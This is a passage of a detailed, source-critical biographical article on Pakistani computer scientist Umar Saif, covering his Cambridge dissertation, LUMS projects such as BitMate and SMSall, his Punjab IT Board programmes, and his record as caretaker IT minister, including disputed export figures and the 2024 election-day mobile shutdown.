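# Umar Saif: computer scientist, head of Punjab's IT board and caretaker IT minister of Pakistan

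## Who is Umar Saif, and what did he do as a researcher?

Umar Saif (born 1979) is a Pakistani computer scientist. He earned a doctorate at Cambridge in 2001, worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and returned to Pakistan in 2005 to teach at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), a private university. From 2011 to 2018 he chaired the Punjab Information Technology Board (PITB), which builds software for the government of Punjab, the most populous of Pakistan's four provinces. From 2013 he was also the first vice-chancellor of Information Technology University, a new public university in Lahore. He left both posts in 2018, joined the Jang media group as chief digital officer and founded the AI analytics company now called aiSight.ai. From August 2023 to March 2024 he ran the federal Ministry of Information Technology and Telecommunication (MoITT) and the science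 ministry in a caretaker government, the unelected cabinet that runs Pakistan between the end of one parliament and the election of the next.

### The Cambridge dissertation

Saif finished a BSc in computer science at LUMS in 1998 and went to Trinity College, Cambridge, as a Commonwealth Scholar. He completed his PhD three years later. Saif writes on his website that he was 22 at the time, but other accounts put his age at 23.

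Saif worked on ubiquitous computing, in which computers built into everyday devices work together without the user's attention. In *Architectures for ubiquitous systems*, his dissertation as published by Cambridge, Saif (2002) asked what software a manufacturer would have to put in a television or hi-fi so that it could work with devices that did not exist when it was made. People keep televisions for years and have no keyboard for upgrading them. Devices also fail without warning or get carried out of the house, and competing manufacturers follow different standards. Saif argued that only a new design at the operating-system level could deal with these problems effectively.

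He started from a working system called AutoHAN (HAN stands for "home area network"). It was the current project at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, which had been experimenting with home networks for five years. Saif credits Daniel Gordon with developing most of its architecture alongside him, under the supervision of David Greaves.

AutoHAN suited what Saif called "dumb" devices, such as kettles and doorbells, which do little more than send and receive simple commands. It follows a publish/subscribe/notify pattern. A device publishes a list of the events it can send or accept, and a program subscribes to the events it needs and receives a notice whenever one happens. The notices travel over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and the lists are written in XML, a text format that labels information with tags. Both were already common, so a householder could control the system from an ordinary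 web browser.

A living-room light, for example, cannot run any of this software, so a proxy, a small program on a more capable machine, runs it on the light's behalf. The proxy broadcasts a message to find the house's directory, DHAN, and registers the light there with its location and the commands it accepts. The entry is a lease, so if the proxy stops renewing it, the entry lapses and the dead light drops out of the directory. The householder's rule is a short script that turns the light off when the last person leaves the room. (In Saif's own example, a badge turns on the television when its wearer walks in.) The script subscribes to the badge reader's events, looks up the light in DHAN and sends it the "off" event when it receives notice that the last person has left. If the subscriber is out of reach at that moment, for instance because of a flat battery, a "care of" machine can hold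 the notice for a fixed period and keep trying to deliver it.

Experience with AutoHAN exposed two weaknesses. DHAN ran on one central server, which is a poor arrangement in a house where any machine may fail. AutoHAN also left spare computing power idle on many of the devices.

UbiqtOS, the operating system that takes up most of the dissertation, was for these stronger devices. A small fixed core, including a Java interpreter, sits in the device's permanent memory, and almost everything else arrives over the network. Saif gave it a directory, UbiqDir, which does the same job as DHAN, except that every device carries its own copy, which notifies it when something nearby changes. A second component runs mobile agents, programs that can move from one device to another, so that a newly bought camera can receive the software it needs for the house it is in. An event system lets extensions attach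 to existing services and change what those services do. A dispatcher chooses which device should carry out an application's request.

Under UbiqtOS, an application on a handheld computer can turn off the living-room lights without any information about which lights exist or where they are. It sends the request "turn off the light" to a dispatcher on the handheld, which a machine in the living room installed beforehand. The dispatcher contains that room's policy, which applies any request that doesn't name a location to the living room. It therefore searches UbiqDir for every light in the room and calls each one's "off" function. AutoHAN required whoever wrote the script to find and address the light, but in UbiqtOS the room supplies that information, so the same application can run in another house without changes.

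Saif compared the time UbiqtOS took for a call from one component to another and back with the time for the same operation in L4, one of the fastest microkernels (operating-system cores kept as small as possible) of the time. On a 266 MHz Pentium II, L4 took 242 processor cycles, while UbiqtOS took 23 between two components in its upper layer and 97 between layers. UbiqtOS was faster mostly because it ran its components in one shared space and relied on Java's type checks to keep them out of each other's memory, so a call between them was an ordinary subroutine call. L4 relies on hardware for this separation. Protection in UbiqtOS was weaker as a result. A component from a trusted source could still take up too much memory or processor time, and Saif conceded that every device would need to store in advance the security keys of every host it trusted. Looking up a service was also slow by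 comparison, at about 2 milliseconds for a request through the simplest dispatcher, though caching reduced this to 0.3.

Other tests covered features that ordinary operating systems lacked. In one, a film playing on a portable DVD player moved to a nearer screen as the viewer walked from room to room, and the switch took about 59 milliseconds once the new screen was in range. All the tests ran on PC hardware, and a version for purpose-built household devices was still only planned when Saif wrote up the work. He admitted that programmers would have to write more complicated applications for UbiqtOS and could not simply reuse their old ones.

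Saif now describes the thesis on his website as work on early versions of mobile operating systems and of what people later called the Internet of Things. "Internet of Things" is a fair description of the problem. "Mobile operating systems" is looser, because UbiqtOS was a system for household devices, including handheld computers, and much of the mobility in it consists of programs moving between machines. Others were also trying to make devices find and use one another, and the dissertation discusses Microsoft's UPnP, Sun's Jini and several university projects.

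### MIT, and the return to Lahore

One of those projects was MIT's Oxygen, whose stated goal was to make computation "as pervasive and free as air". Saif opened a chapter of his dissertation with that line, and after Cambridge he worked on the project.

Accounts of how long he stayed do not quite agree. When the Karachi newspaper Dawn reported his appointment as vice-chancellor in January 2013, it dated his postdoctoral work to 2002 and added that he had been a research scientist at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Saif dates his part in Oxygen from 2002 to 2006, but the later date is hard to reconcile with his return to Pakistan in 2005, or with his statement on the same page that he has worked on technology for the developing world since that year. By his own account, Oxygen was a $50 million project and he was a member of its core team. He also calls Oxygen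 a precursor to many later mobile technologies, but that describes the whole project and gives little indication of his share of it.

At LUMS, Saif switched to research on computing for poor or badly connected users, a field called "information and communication technologies for development", or ICTD. Researchers at Cambridge and MIT had been planning for a world with a networked computer in every appliance, but most people in Pakistan had no internet connection. Associated Press (2011) reported roughly 20 million internet users in a population of 187 million, and more than 108 million mobile phone subscribers. Saif led a group of LUMS students who worked on ICTD under the name Dritte.

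Saif says he does not publish on a system unless it has had a real effect, and his benchmark is that it has reached at least 10,000 people. This standard is unusual, and attractive in a field with many pilot projects. But it relies heavily on user counts, and for most of his systems those counts come from Saif or his companies.

### BitMate

BitMate was a program for downloading large files over a slow connection. It used BitTorrent, a method in which people who are downloading a file also send pieces of it to each other. A BitTorrent program can upload to only a few peers at a time. It gives most of its upload capacity to peers that have recently sent it data at a good rate, a policy known as tit-for-tat. It gives a little to peers without such a history, in case they send data back at a good rate, which is called an "optimistic unchoke". This often fails for someone on a slow connection,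 because a fast machine that receives their data can trade with faster peers instead and sends nothing back.

Saif told the news site TorrentFreak that his remedy was to give optimistic unchokes to peers with similarly slow connections, who were more likely to reciprocate. BitMate left tit-for-tat unchanged, reduced traffic between internet providers, and avoided fetching the same data twice. The team built it on Vuze, an existing BitTorrent program, with a grant from the US State Department, and released it in February 2011 after almost two years of trials on real and artificial groups of downloaders.

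In the trials, BitMate raised download speeds by up to 70% on slow connections, and SourceForge's *BitMate*, the project's download page, gives the same figure. Saif made a larger claim to TorrentFreak, saying BitMate could "almost double" performance in the conditions it was designed for. A 70% gain, the top of the range, cuts a ten-minute download to just under six minutes, while a doubling cuts it to five. The results are the developers' own. The research paper, *BitTorrent for the less privileged* (Khan and Saif, 2011), appeared that November at HotNets, a workshop on computer networks, with Umair Waheed Khan as first author.

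On a second page of his website, Saif says that BitTorrent is "unfair" to people with slow connections and that BitMate makes it fair. But Bharambe, Herley and Padmanabhan simulated the protocol in *Some Observations on BitTorrent Performance* and found that slow peers systematically took more data than they gave whenever fast peers were around. The two claims can both be right, because Saif means that slow users get poor service, while the simulation compared what each user took with what each contributed. BitMate's developers also used "fairness" in the second sense. They reported improving it by up to 1000%, measured by the slow user's upload contribution. Raising that contribution would shrink the imbalance that Bharambe and colleagues found.

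As Saif described it, BitMate made users with slow connections better trading partners for one another, wherever they were. Most people who have read about BitMate will have seen a misleading description of it, in which neighbours pool their bandwidth. When MIT Technology Review put Saif on its TR35, a yearly list of 35 innovators under the age of 35, Bjoran wrote in the citation, *Umar Saif* (2011), that BitMate lets users in the same area pool the bandwidth of their connections, typically halving download times. The Associated Press repeated the point about pooling a few weeks later. BitMate did not join several slow lines into one faster line, and the closest it came to pooling was its preference for keeping traffic within one provider's network.

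According to the citation, an average Pakistani landline carried about 32 kilobits, or 4 kilobytes, per second. At that rate, a five-megabyte file takes over twenty minutes to download. The rate is also slightly below the range BitMate was meant for, which was 5 to 20 kilobytes per second.

Bjoran reported that the program was downloaded more than 30,000 times, from 173 countries, in roughly its first six months. Saif has since put the total at over 43,000, from 198 countries and regions. If both figures are right, most of the downloads came in that first half-year. Neither figure measures how many people kept using the program.

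### SMSall

SMSall needed no internet connection. Saif traces it to the October 2005 earthquake in Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, which killed about 80,000 people just as he was moving back to Pakistan. Rescue workers were having trouble coordinating, so he wrote a program that could relay one text message to thousands of phones.

The service that grew out of it was simple to use, according to the Associated Press. People joined a group by texting a particular number, and any message they then sent to that number went to every other subscriber. This gave people with basic phones something like the group messaging on Facebook or Twitter. The company made money from a small charge on each message. Bjoran dates the launch to 2008 and mentions blood drives and searches for missing people among the service's uses.

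Thousands of lawyers also used SMSall to help organise the 2008 protests against President Pervez Musharraf, and by 2011 political parties were using it too. It suited Imran Khan's Tehreek-e-Insaf, which had few local offices. The party's general secretary, Arif Alvi, told the Associated Press that its SMSall group had attracted more than 300,000 members in about a month.

Students also helped create SMSall. Writing in Dawn about the TR35 award, contributor Bushra Shehzad credited both SMSall and BitMate to Saif and a team of his students at LUMS. Group texting had already caught on at LUMS. Dawn's *Technopreneurs* profiled ChOpaal, a free service that a team of LUMS students founded in 2007 and that had over a million users. Dawn explained elsewhere that users created "tags" to which others could subscribe by phone. It is unclear how ChOpaal and SMSall were related.

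Reports from 2011 give SMSall 2.4 million, 2.5 million or 2.7 million users and about four billion messages. Their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a press release reproduced at the time in The News International's *MIT honours Dr Umar Saif* also had "close to 4 billion", which suggests that the newspapers were drawing on a common source close to Saif. It is also unclear which messages were counted. The Associated Press wrote that users had sent them, while Bjoran wrote that the service had been used to send them to users. The difference is enormous in a system where one text to a large group becomes 300,000 texts. For later years there are only Saif's totals, 13 million users on one page of his website and 14 million on another, with no indication of whether a "user" is someone who joined once or someone who was still sending messages. Independent reporting on who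 was using SMSall leaves no doubt that it was large for a research project, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Polly and the CHI award

By 2011 Saif was working with Carnegie Mellon University on speech-based services for people who could not read text messages. The best known of these is Polly. His biographies mention the best-paper award that work on Polly won in 2013 at CHI, the main international conference on how people use computers.

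Raza, Ul Haq and colleagues (2013), in *Job Opportunities through Entertainment*, studied whether telephone services could spread through entertainment among people with little schooling. Callers to a service named Polly recorded a short message, which the system distorted to make the voice funny, and sent it to friends. These messages were meant to draw people to the service. Friends who received one learned to use Polly without training or reading, and could then listen to job advertisements that staff had picked from newspapers and recorded in the local language.

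The researchers introduced Polly to five low-skilled workers in Lahore in May 2012. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Polly Wants … to Give Information*, 85,000 people had used it within months, and about a year after the launch almost 165,000 people had made more than 600,000 calls. About 34,000 people, roughly one caller in five, had listened to the job advertisements, nearly 400,000 times in total. Interest in the game itself fell quickly once the novelty wore off.

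These numbers are more trustworthy than those for SMSall because they come from the records of a telephone system that the researchers ran as an experiment, with a known starting point and period, and because they appeared in a peer-reviewed paper. They do not include how many listeners found a job. Agha Ali Raza of Carnegie Mellon was the lead author, and Saif was the sixth of seven authors, five of whom, including him, were at LUMS.

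### The research awards

The TR35 award of August 2011, which cited BitMate and SMSall, did the most to make Saif known outside his field. Dawn later called him the first Pakistani on the list, but the 2011 press release, as printed in The News International, described him only as the first in the previous decade.

The World Economic Forum had already named him a Young Global Leader in 2010, and his website lists a Digital Inclusion award from Microsoft Research (2006) and best-paper awards in 2007 and 2008, the earlier one from the ICTD conference. In 2011 he also received a Google Faculty Research Award, which Dawn again described as a first for a Pakistani. Saif says he held it jointly with researchers at Berkeley, for a base station that gives a single village its own mobile network. He says Berkeley's part of the work led to Endaga, a company Facebook later bought. He had little time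 to follow it up from Lahore, because in November 2011 he took over PITB at the invitation of Punjab's chief minister.

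## What did he build in Punjab, and how well did it work?

Soon after the TR35 award, Shehbaz Sharif, then chief minister of Punjab and later prime minister of Pakistan, invited Saif to breakfast. Saif thought the call was a hoax, and Sharif's office had to phone several more times before he came, according to a 2018 profile in Profit, a Pakistani business magazine. Jawaid Ghani, a LUMS professor who was then chairman of PITB, was also there. Ghani wanted to take a year off for religious preaching and had suggested Saif as his replacement.

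Saif was about to spend a paid sabbatical year in the United States, working with researchers from Berkeley, and he doubted he would fit into a slow-moving bureaucracy. But he had always felt that things in Pakistan needed fixing, and he told Profit that he would have felt like a hypocrite if he had refused. He accepted once Sharif agreed to help him set up an IT university.

PITB grew from about 100 employees in 2011 to about 1,000 in 2018. Profit credits it with more than 240 completed projects in Punjab, while Saif writes on his website that it developed over 300 systems for areas including policing, courts, tax collection, schools and hospitals. Neither total separates province-wide systems from small ones, so they are a poor guide to what PITB achieved. In several of the best-known systems, government employees in the field used cheap smartphones to prove they had done a job, and senior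 officials followed the results on a screen.

### Dengue

In 2011 an epidemic of dengue fever, a mosquito-borne disease, sickened more than 21,000 people in Punjab, most of them in Lahore, and killed more than 350. According to *Technology and Universal Health Coverage*, the first digital response came too late to make a difference. It gave inspectors in a single district smartphones with an app for checking health facilities. Saif was running PITB by the time the government tried again for the 2012 season, with newly hired programmers and money from a World Bank innovation fund.

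In the new system, workers take photographs before and after they spray a house or drain standing water. The app adds the time, GPS coordinates and type of activity, and sends everything to a central server. Computer operators in the public hospitals enter each dengue patient, and staff record the location of the patient's home. Officials can then see where cases are appearing and whether anyone has treated the area. Health officials from the towns most at risk have to report on their work at a weekly meeting.

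*Quantifying the localized relationship between vector containment activities and dengue incidence* (Abdur Rehman, Salje and colleagues, 2020) used nearly four million of these records, from Lahore and Rawalpindi, to find out which activities worked. PITB supplied the data, and Saif was one of the six authors. The researchers selected patients for whom workers had carried out only one type of activity within 20 metres of home in the month before symptoms began. They matched each of them with a patient in the same part of the city who had had no activity near home.

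Where workers had fogged the area with insecticide, a new case was 20% less likely to appear within 100 metres over the next 30 days. Where they had sprayed inside buildings, it was 10% less likely. Both estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 4–34% and 1–19%. The comparison was inconclusive for the other five activities, which included shredding old tyres and stocking ponds with fish that eat larvae, because too few patients lived near only one of them. The researchers also could not rule out that spraying only delayed infections. They tested the spraying, not the app, so the results do not show whether workers sprayed more because they had to photograph it.

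The Punjab government and PITB also started and funded a project to forecast dengue from calls to a helpline. The helpline opened in September 2011 and had up to 100 operators during an outbreak. Callers described their symptoms, and if these resembled dengue, the operator directed them to a nearby hospital and told them whether it had beds. Callers could also ask for spraying or report stagnant water. The operator categorized each call and noted the caller's location.

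In *Fine-grained dengue forecasting using telephone triage services* (2016), Abdur Rehman, Kalyanaraman and colleagues used the calls about symptoms to predict the number of suspected cases two weeks later in each of Lahore's ten towns. Call numbers alone can mislead because more people ring when the government is advertising the helpline, so the researchers also included the number of awareness campaigns in each town. They added the city's temperature, humidity and rainfall, and made the predictions with a random forest, which here averaged the predictions of 500 decision trees.

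The median correlation between predicted and reported cases, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.85 across the ten towns, where 1 would be a perfect match. With weather data alone it was 0.51, so the calls and campaign records added a lot. But the test was easier than real forecasting, because the researchers divided two years of weekly data at random into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. The model could therefore learn from the weeks just after the one it was predicting, which the live system could not do. Saif helped design the study and write the paper, so this peer-reviewed evidence comes from insiders. Ben Althouse of the Santa Fe Institute told the science journalist Edd Gent that most researchers who predict infectious diseases rarely build a way for people to use the predictions.

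Saif himself claims much more, writing that the monitoring system recorded over 100 million activities in seven years and cut dengue in Punjab from over 30,000 cases in 2011 to "a few dozen" in later years. The "few dozen" figure is wrong, since the 2020 paper he co-authored reports 7,890 confirmed cases in Rawalpindi alone between 2014 and 2017.

Dengue cases in Lahore fell sharply after 2011 but rose again in 2013. *Big city, small world* (Kraemer, Perkins and colleagues, 2015) reports 18,020 suspected and confirmed cases in the city in 2011, 4,013 in 2012, 11,516 in 2013 and 1,799 in 2014. The 2016 forecasting paper reports a steeper fall in confirmed cases there, from 21,000 in 2011 to 257 in 2012 and 1,600 in 2013, but its 2011 figure looks like the total for the whole province. Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway, since an epidemic leaves many people immune to the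 strain that caused it. PITB's system may well have helped, but these totals don't show by how much.

### Clinics and vaccinators

The strongest evidence on smartphone monitoring in Punjab comes from a randomised trial of an app for clinic inspectors that was largely the work of people other than Saif. The International Growth Centre's *Monitoring the Monitors* credits the programme to Zubair Bhatti, a former civil servant, and Asim Fayaz, a LUMS computer science graduate, who put it into practice for the Health Department.

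Inspectors were supposed to visit every rural clinic once a month and fill in a paper form. Before the trial, only 23% of clinics had received their monthly inspection, and a doctor was present at 24% during opening hours. The app replaced the form and recorded the place and time of each visit. The inspector had to appear in a photograph with every member of staff marked as present. The results went straight to a dashboard for senior health officials.

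In an early version of *Data and Policy Decisions*, Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2019) describe introducing the app in 18 of 35 districts, chosen at random. Their staff visited 850 clinics unannounced, once before the app arrived and twice afterwards. In the final version, Callen and colleagues (2020) report that after six months, 51.9% of clinics in the districts with the app had been inspected recently, compared with 25.5% in the other districts. After a year the figures were 33.8% and 23.5%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Staff attendance showed no clear improvement.

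A second test had a better result. If more than three of a clinic's seven staff were absent during an inspection, the dashboard highlighted the clinic in red. The researchers compared clinics on either side of that threshold and found doctors present at 41.3% of the highlighted ones on later visits, against 23.6% of the others. Other staff did not attend more often. The effect of monitoring the inspectors faded, but this result suggests that the data helped when a senior official could quickly see where to intervene. The last visits took place in October 2012, less than a year after Saif joined PITB, so the trial is only indirect evidence about his later systems. Those systems did, however, also rely on photographs and GPS records.

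One of these was E-Vaccs, for the health workers who vaccinate children. Punjab tried it in four districts from June 2014 and had extended it to the whole province by October 2015. *Area-based determinants of outreach vaccination for reaching vulnerable populations* describes how the worker's phone sent a picture of the child, with the time and location, to a central server. All the records for December 2019 and some from early 2018 were missing.

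Vaccinators' attendance fell from 97% to 54% after the app was introduced, according to *COVID-19 and Vaccination Campaigns as “Western Plots” in Pakistan*. The paper's explanations include unfamiliar technology, resistance to the app, and a belief that no one would face consequences for failing to log in. The old records may also have overstated attendance, in which case the app was working as intended.

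The reported gains in vaccination are hard to compare. Saif says that the "geographic coverage" of routine vaccination rose from 18% to 88% in less than two years. In *PITB's Projects Were Part of Globally Discussed Case Studies* (2018), PITB credited E-Vaccs with raising child vaccination from 43% to 83%. The World Bank's *Technology is transforming governance in Pakistan* puts Punjab's immunisation rate in 2014 at 49%. Saif's figures may refer to the share of places that vaccinators reached, and the other two sources' figures to the share of children they vaccinated, which would explain the different starting points. None of these figures comes with a comparison group, so the app's effect cannot be separated from the effects of whatever else the province was doing about vaccination.

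### Citizen feedback and land records

PITB says on its web page that it started the *Citizen Feedback Monitoring Program* in 2012. But Masud (2015), in *Calling In Against Corruption*, traces the scheme to Bhatti, the designer of the clinic app, who was running the district of Jhang in 2008. Bhatti telephoned people who had just registered property and asked how officials had treated them. Sharif wanted the idea extended to the whole province, and PITB was already providing web forms for it in 2010, before Saif arrived. Saif's contribution came after the 2013 election, when the government turned to other problems and PITB under him kept the programme going. From April 2014 its staff sent district heads a weekly text message naming the offices with the worst feedback or the fewest records.

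A clerk who provides a service, such as issuing a driving licence, notes the citizen's mobile number. The citizen later gets a text message or, since 2016, an automated call asking whether he or she was satisfied and, if not, why. Analysts at PITB compile the answers by service and district. Punjab's most senior civil servant reviews them every quarter with officials, who record what they have done in response.

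An obvious weakness is that the clerk whose work is under review supplies the telephone number. Iqbal (2019), who ran the programme at PITB, writes in *Improving Public Service Delivery in Pakistan through Citizen Feedback* that PITB suspected officials of entering wrong numbers on purpose. PITB responded by taking numbers directly from the services' databases, but by 2019 it had done this for only some services. Officials also had no legal duty to act on complaints, which Iqbal regards as a serious handicap.

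By 2019 the programme had contacted 29 million people, and officials had taken 41,600 corrective measures, from warnings to suspensions. That is about one for every 700 people contacted. The World Economic Forum (2016) reported over a million replies from over nine million contacts, or roughly one in nine. PITB's 2018 figure of more than 25 million citizens who had "used" the programme therefore seems to count everyone it tried to reach.

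In 2014 the World Bank commissioned a telephone survey of more than 20,000 people whom the programme had covered. Masud reports that 55% thought services had improved, but only 30% thought the programme had reduced corruption, which was its original purpose. Iqbal reports that the share of hospital patients who said they had received their prescribed medicines free rose from 46% in October 2015 to 77% in March 2019. He attributes the rise to the feedback, though he has no comparison with hospitals outside the programme.

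The World Bank's *Improving Public Sector Performance through Innovation and Inter-Agency Coordination* (2018) included citizen feedback and smartphone monitoring in Punjab among 15 case studies from around the world. According to The Express Tribune's *PITB’s projects lauded in World Bank report* (2018), Saif welcomed this as recognition of two PITB projects and said that eight countries had copied the board's apps. The World Bank wrote that each case showed a tangible effect, but cautioned that it was not presenting them as global best practice.

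The evidence on land records is thinner. In Punjab, local officials called patwaris keep the records of who owns which land, and they have a reputation for taking bribes. Saif told Profit that the owners' recorded shares of a plot sometimes added up to more than 100%. A computer system doesn't accept a total above 100%, so officials had to settle the excess claims before entering them. He also wanted to publish the records so that people could report neighbours who paid too little property tax.

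This would make some frauds harder, but a wrong entry can still add up to 100%. Saif said in 2018 that people could still claim some urban land by faking a registration, paying the property tax and using the receipt in court. Profit gives no figures for disputes resolved or bribes avoided. It links the work to a bullet that hit Saif's office in 2017 while he was in Dubai, and reports that intelligence agencies considered it a warning from his enemies.

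### Information Technology University

Sharif kept his side of the bargain. According to Profit, the Punjab government appointed Saif the new university's first vice-chancellor on 19 January 2013, and its charter followed in March. He was 34, and Profit describes him as the youngest vice-chancellor at the time.

In an interview for *A Professor With A Western Past Remakes Pakistan's Entrepreneurial Future* (High, 2014), Saif described a university with a public charter that would be run like a private one and concentrate on local problems. In one of its main courses, students worked with grassroots organisations on issues such as clean drinking water and maternal health. The university worked closely with PITB. It paid two of the helpline study's authors as research assistants, while PITB provided much of the data. Saif headed both institutions, which made such cooperation easy but left the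 university poorly placed to judge PITB's work independently.

Profit reported that the university had about 100 faculty members and 1,200 students in 2018, while Saif's website lists close to 80 faculty members and over 1,000 students. Saif said that 25,000 people had applied for its undergraduate programmes that year and that it had accepted 251, or 1%. That is remarkable demand for a five-year-old university, though an acceptance rate also depends on the number of places. He calls it Pakistan's "first research university", but this is difficult to accept because he had already won international research awards while teaching at another university, LUMS.

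### Plan9 and e-Rozgaar

In 2012 PITB opened Plan9, an incubator in Lahore that helped young technology entrepreneurs set up companies. Saif calls it Pakistan's "first large startup incubator", while Profit calls it "one of the first". Saif had already run a small incubator, the Saif Center of Innovation, which LUMS (2017) also describes as "one of the first" in the country.

More than 160 companies had graduated from Plan9 by 2018, with a combined valuation of $70 million. Saif later put the figures at over 200 companies and over $100 million. That is roughly half a million dollars per company, but an average can hide a few successes and many failures, and valuations are estimates of what companies are worth, not what they have earned. Profit also reports that other incubators across Pakistan copied the model, which may have mattered more than the companies.

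The e-Rozgaar centres trained people to find freelance work online. Saif calls the programme Pakistan's largest for online freelancing. In 2018 he told Profit that it could easily train a million people, and that the goal was for each to earn $30 a day, or about 100,000 rupees a month. His website reports over 10,000 trainees with total earnings of over 200 million rupees. That averages about 20,000 rupees per trainee in all, a fifth of the goal for a single month, though some trainees may have had little time to earn anything when he made the count.

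### Honours and removal

Saif received the Sitara-i-Imtiaz, one of Pakistan's highest civil awards, for his work in education and information technology. He dates the award to 2014 and LUMS dates it to 2015, probably because the government announces these awards in August and presents them the following March. In November 2016 he joined Sharif's provincial cabinet as an adviser to the chief minister. The British Council gave him its alumni award for professional achievement in March 2017, and in April 2018 he became a UNESCO chair in ICTD, an academic post.

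Sharif's party lost power in Punjab in the July 2018 elections, and Imran Khan's Tehreek-e-Insaf formed the new provincial government. Saif was unsure whether it would keep him. He told Profit that he had been one of four or five people around Sharif who "largely planned everything", and that some might hold this against him. He also suggested that e-Rozgaar could help the new government keep its promise of ten million jobs. On 12 November 2018 the government asked him to step down as chairman of PITB and as vice-chancellor.

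## What did he do as caretaker minister, and what was his part in the AI policy?

Saif returned to government on 17 August 2023, almost five years after Punjab removed him. He joined Anwaar ul Haq Kakar's caretaker cabinet as federal minister for IT and telecommunication and for science and technology, and left when the cabinet dissolved on 4 March 2024.

Section 230 of Pakistan's Elections Act 2017 limits a caretaker cabinet to business that is routine, urgent and reversible, and forbids major policy decisions except on urgent matters. In July 2023 parliament loosened the rule so that caretakers could act on existing international agreements and certain investment projects already under way. A caretaker minister can prepare many plans, but the next government decides whether to carry out most of them.

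### Finished, started and announced

On 18 February 2024, Saif said in a video message that the caretaker government had met 13 of its 15 goals for the IT sector in five months, according to the Press Information Department's *Govt achieves 13 goals, out of 15, set to promote IT sector* (2024). The count is generous, because several of the measures he then described were still plans.

The cabinet approved the National Space Policy in December 2023. It allows international companies to offer communication services in Pakistan through low-orbit satellites, which have less signal delay than traditional ones because they are closer to the ground. Umar Saif's website describes the policy as preparation for services like Starlink, which is fair because the policy did not itself license any provider.

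Saif also lists Pakistan's first national computer emergency response team (CERT), which deals with cyberattacks. ProPakistani's *IT Ministry's National AI Policy Still in Draft Phase With Zero Progress* (2024) includes the CERT Rules 2023 among the regulations in place that October, so the team's legal basis remained after the caretaker government left office.

Three other measures had begun but were incomplete when he gave his tally:

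- **Telecom tribunal.** It was to hear the industry's disputes in place of the High Courts. Saif spoke of it as established, but the law ministry still had to nominate its chair and members.
- **Pakistan Startup Fund.** The government had allocated 2 billion rupees. The fund would provide 30% of a startup's capital and venture capitalists the other 70%, so spending all of it would require about 4.7 billion rupees of private money.
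- **e-Rozgaar centres.** Saif took the name from his Punjab training programme and planned 10,000 centres across the country, with fast internet, backup power and work space for freelancers. The project had started, and he said that centres in several cities were nearing completion.

According to the press release, Saif predicted that the finished centres would soon raise IT exports by $10 billion a year, about three times what Pakistan's IT sector exported in the year to June 2024. He may have meant a rise *to* $10 billion, the national target he mentioned elsewhere that month.

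Saif's website lists 300 MHz of radio spectrum for 5G as "allocated", but in February 2024 the government had yet to auction it. Saif expected 5G services by July or August, but said the fibre network had to grow first because only 6,000 of roughly 56,000 mobile towers were connected to it. In May his successor was still preparing for the launch, according to Arab News, and 5G services did not start that summer.

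The website's claim that he "made arrangements to introduce PayPal in Pakistan" also needs qualifying, because Saif himself said in February 2024 that PayPal was not coming. Under the agreement he described, foreign clients would pay from their own PayPal accounts and a third party would pass the money to freelancers in Pakistan, which could still be useful to them.

### Did IT exports grow by 32%?

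On 13 February 2024 Saif told an audience of exporters in Lahore that IT exports had risen by a record 32% in the previous 60 days. Business Recorder's *‘IT exports rise 32pc in 60 days’ due to SIFC’s decisions* reports that he credited the Special Investment Facilitation Council (SIFC), a civil and military body set up in 2023 to speed up investment. At the same event he gave 550 companies a total of 825 million rupees in prizes for increasing their exports. His website now says exports grew by over 32% "during his tenure", rather than in 60 days.

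He did not say which months he was comparing. The table uses official figures, with those for August and October calculated by subtracting the other months from the quarterly and half-yearly totals.

| Month | IT exports (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | 214 |
| August 2023 | 236 |
| September 2023 | 206 |
| October 2023 | 237 |
| November 2023 | 259 |
| December 2023 | 303 |
| January 2024 | 265 |

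The 60-day claim is not literally true, because exports fell by 13% between December and January. Two other comparisons come close to it, and Saif probably had something like one of them in mind. December's exports were 28% above October's, and exports for December and January together were 30% above those for the same two months a year earlier, according to the figures in the Press Information Department's *Remarkable Increase of ICT Exports by 22.67% in December 2023* (2024) and the Associated Press of Pakistan's *IT exports up by 39% in January* (2024).

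The claim about his whole tenure is harder to defend. Exports in January were 24% higher than in July, the last full month before he took office, while December's were 42% higher, so the result depends heavily on the month chosen. Comparing longer periods with the same period a year earlier is more reliable. Exports for July to December were 9% higher than a year earlier, and those for July to January were 13% higher.

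Saif published the 13% figure himself on 21 February. Five days later he told a television channel that exports had risen by 13% in the previous 30 days, according to Daily Times' *IT Minister forecasts bright future as Pakistan’s IT exports surge* (2024). This looks like the seven-month figure, given for the wrong period.

IT exports rose by 24% to $3.223 billion in the fiscal year from July 2023 to June 2024, according to State Bank of Pakistan data reported in ProPakistani's *IT Exports Up By 42% in September 2024* (2024). Growth was fastest from February to June, when exports were about 40% higher than a year earlier, and Saif was out of office for nearly four of those five months. Shaza Fatima Khawaja, who took over IT in March 2024, called the year's increase a direct result of Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif's vision, according to the Press Information Department. Exports grew by another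 18% the following year, to $3.8 billion, according to Nukta's *Pakistan’s IT exports rise 18% to $3.8 Billion in FY25*.

Some of this growth may not have been new business. Trade Chronicle points out that the official figure measures the money technology companies send home to Pakistan, and Saif estimated that they were keeping $1–2 billion abroad. The State Bank had raised the share of export earnings that companies could hold in foreign currency from 35% to 50%. This change and a stable rupee made it less costly to bring the money home. In Profit's *Pakistan’s IT exports soar 9% MoM to $259mn in November* (2023), analysts at Topline Pakistan Research call the new limit the main reason for November's growth.

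Saif also credited this change, and said his ministry had worked for it with the SIFC and the State Bank. If so, he can fairly claim to have helped raise the recorded figure, but it is much less clear that Pakistani companies sold more software because of him.

### The election-day shutdown

On 8 February 2024, the day of the general election, the government suspended mobile services across the country. Mobile internet was down from about seven in the morning until about eight in the evening, according to the Internet Society's *No mobile data during elections in Pakistan*, which attributes the order to the Interior Ministry. The News' *Polling marred by mobile phone service, internet shutdown* reported that the caretaker government had promised to keep the networks running.

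The Human Rights Commission of Pakistan said the government had acted despite a Sindh High Court direction to keep the internet on, and Amnesty International called the suspension "a blunt attack" on freedom of expression and assembly, Dawn reported. The monitoring group NetBlocks, quoted by Digital Rights Monitor (2024), said the blackout followed months of digital censorship aimed at the opposition.

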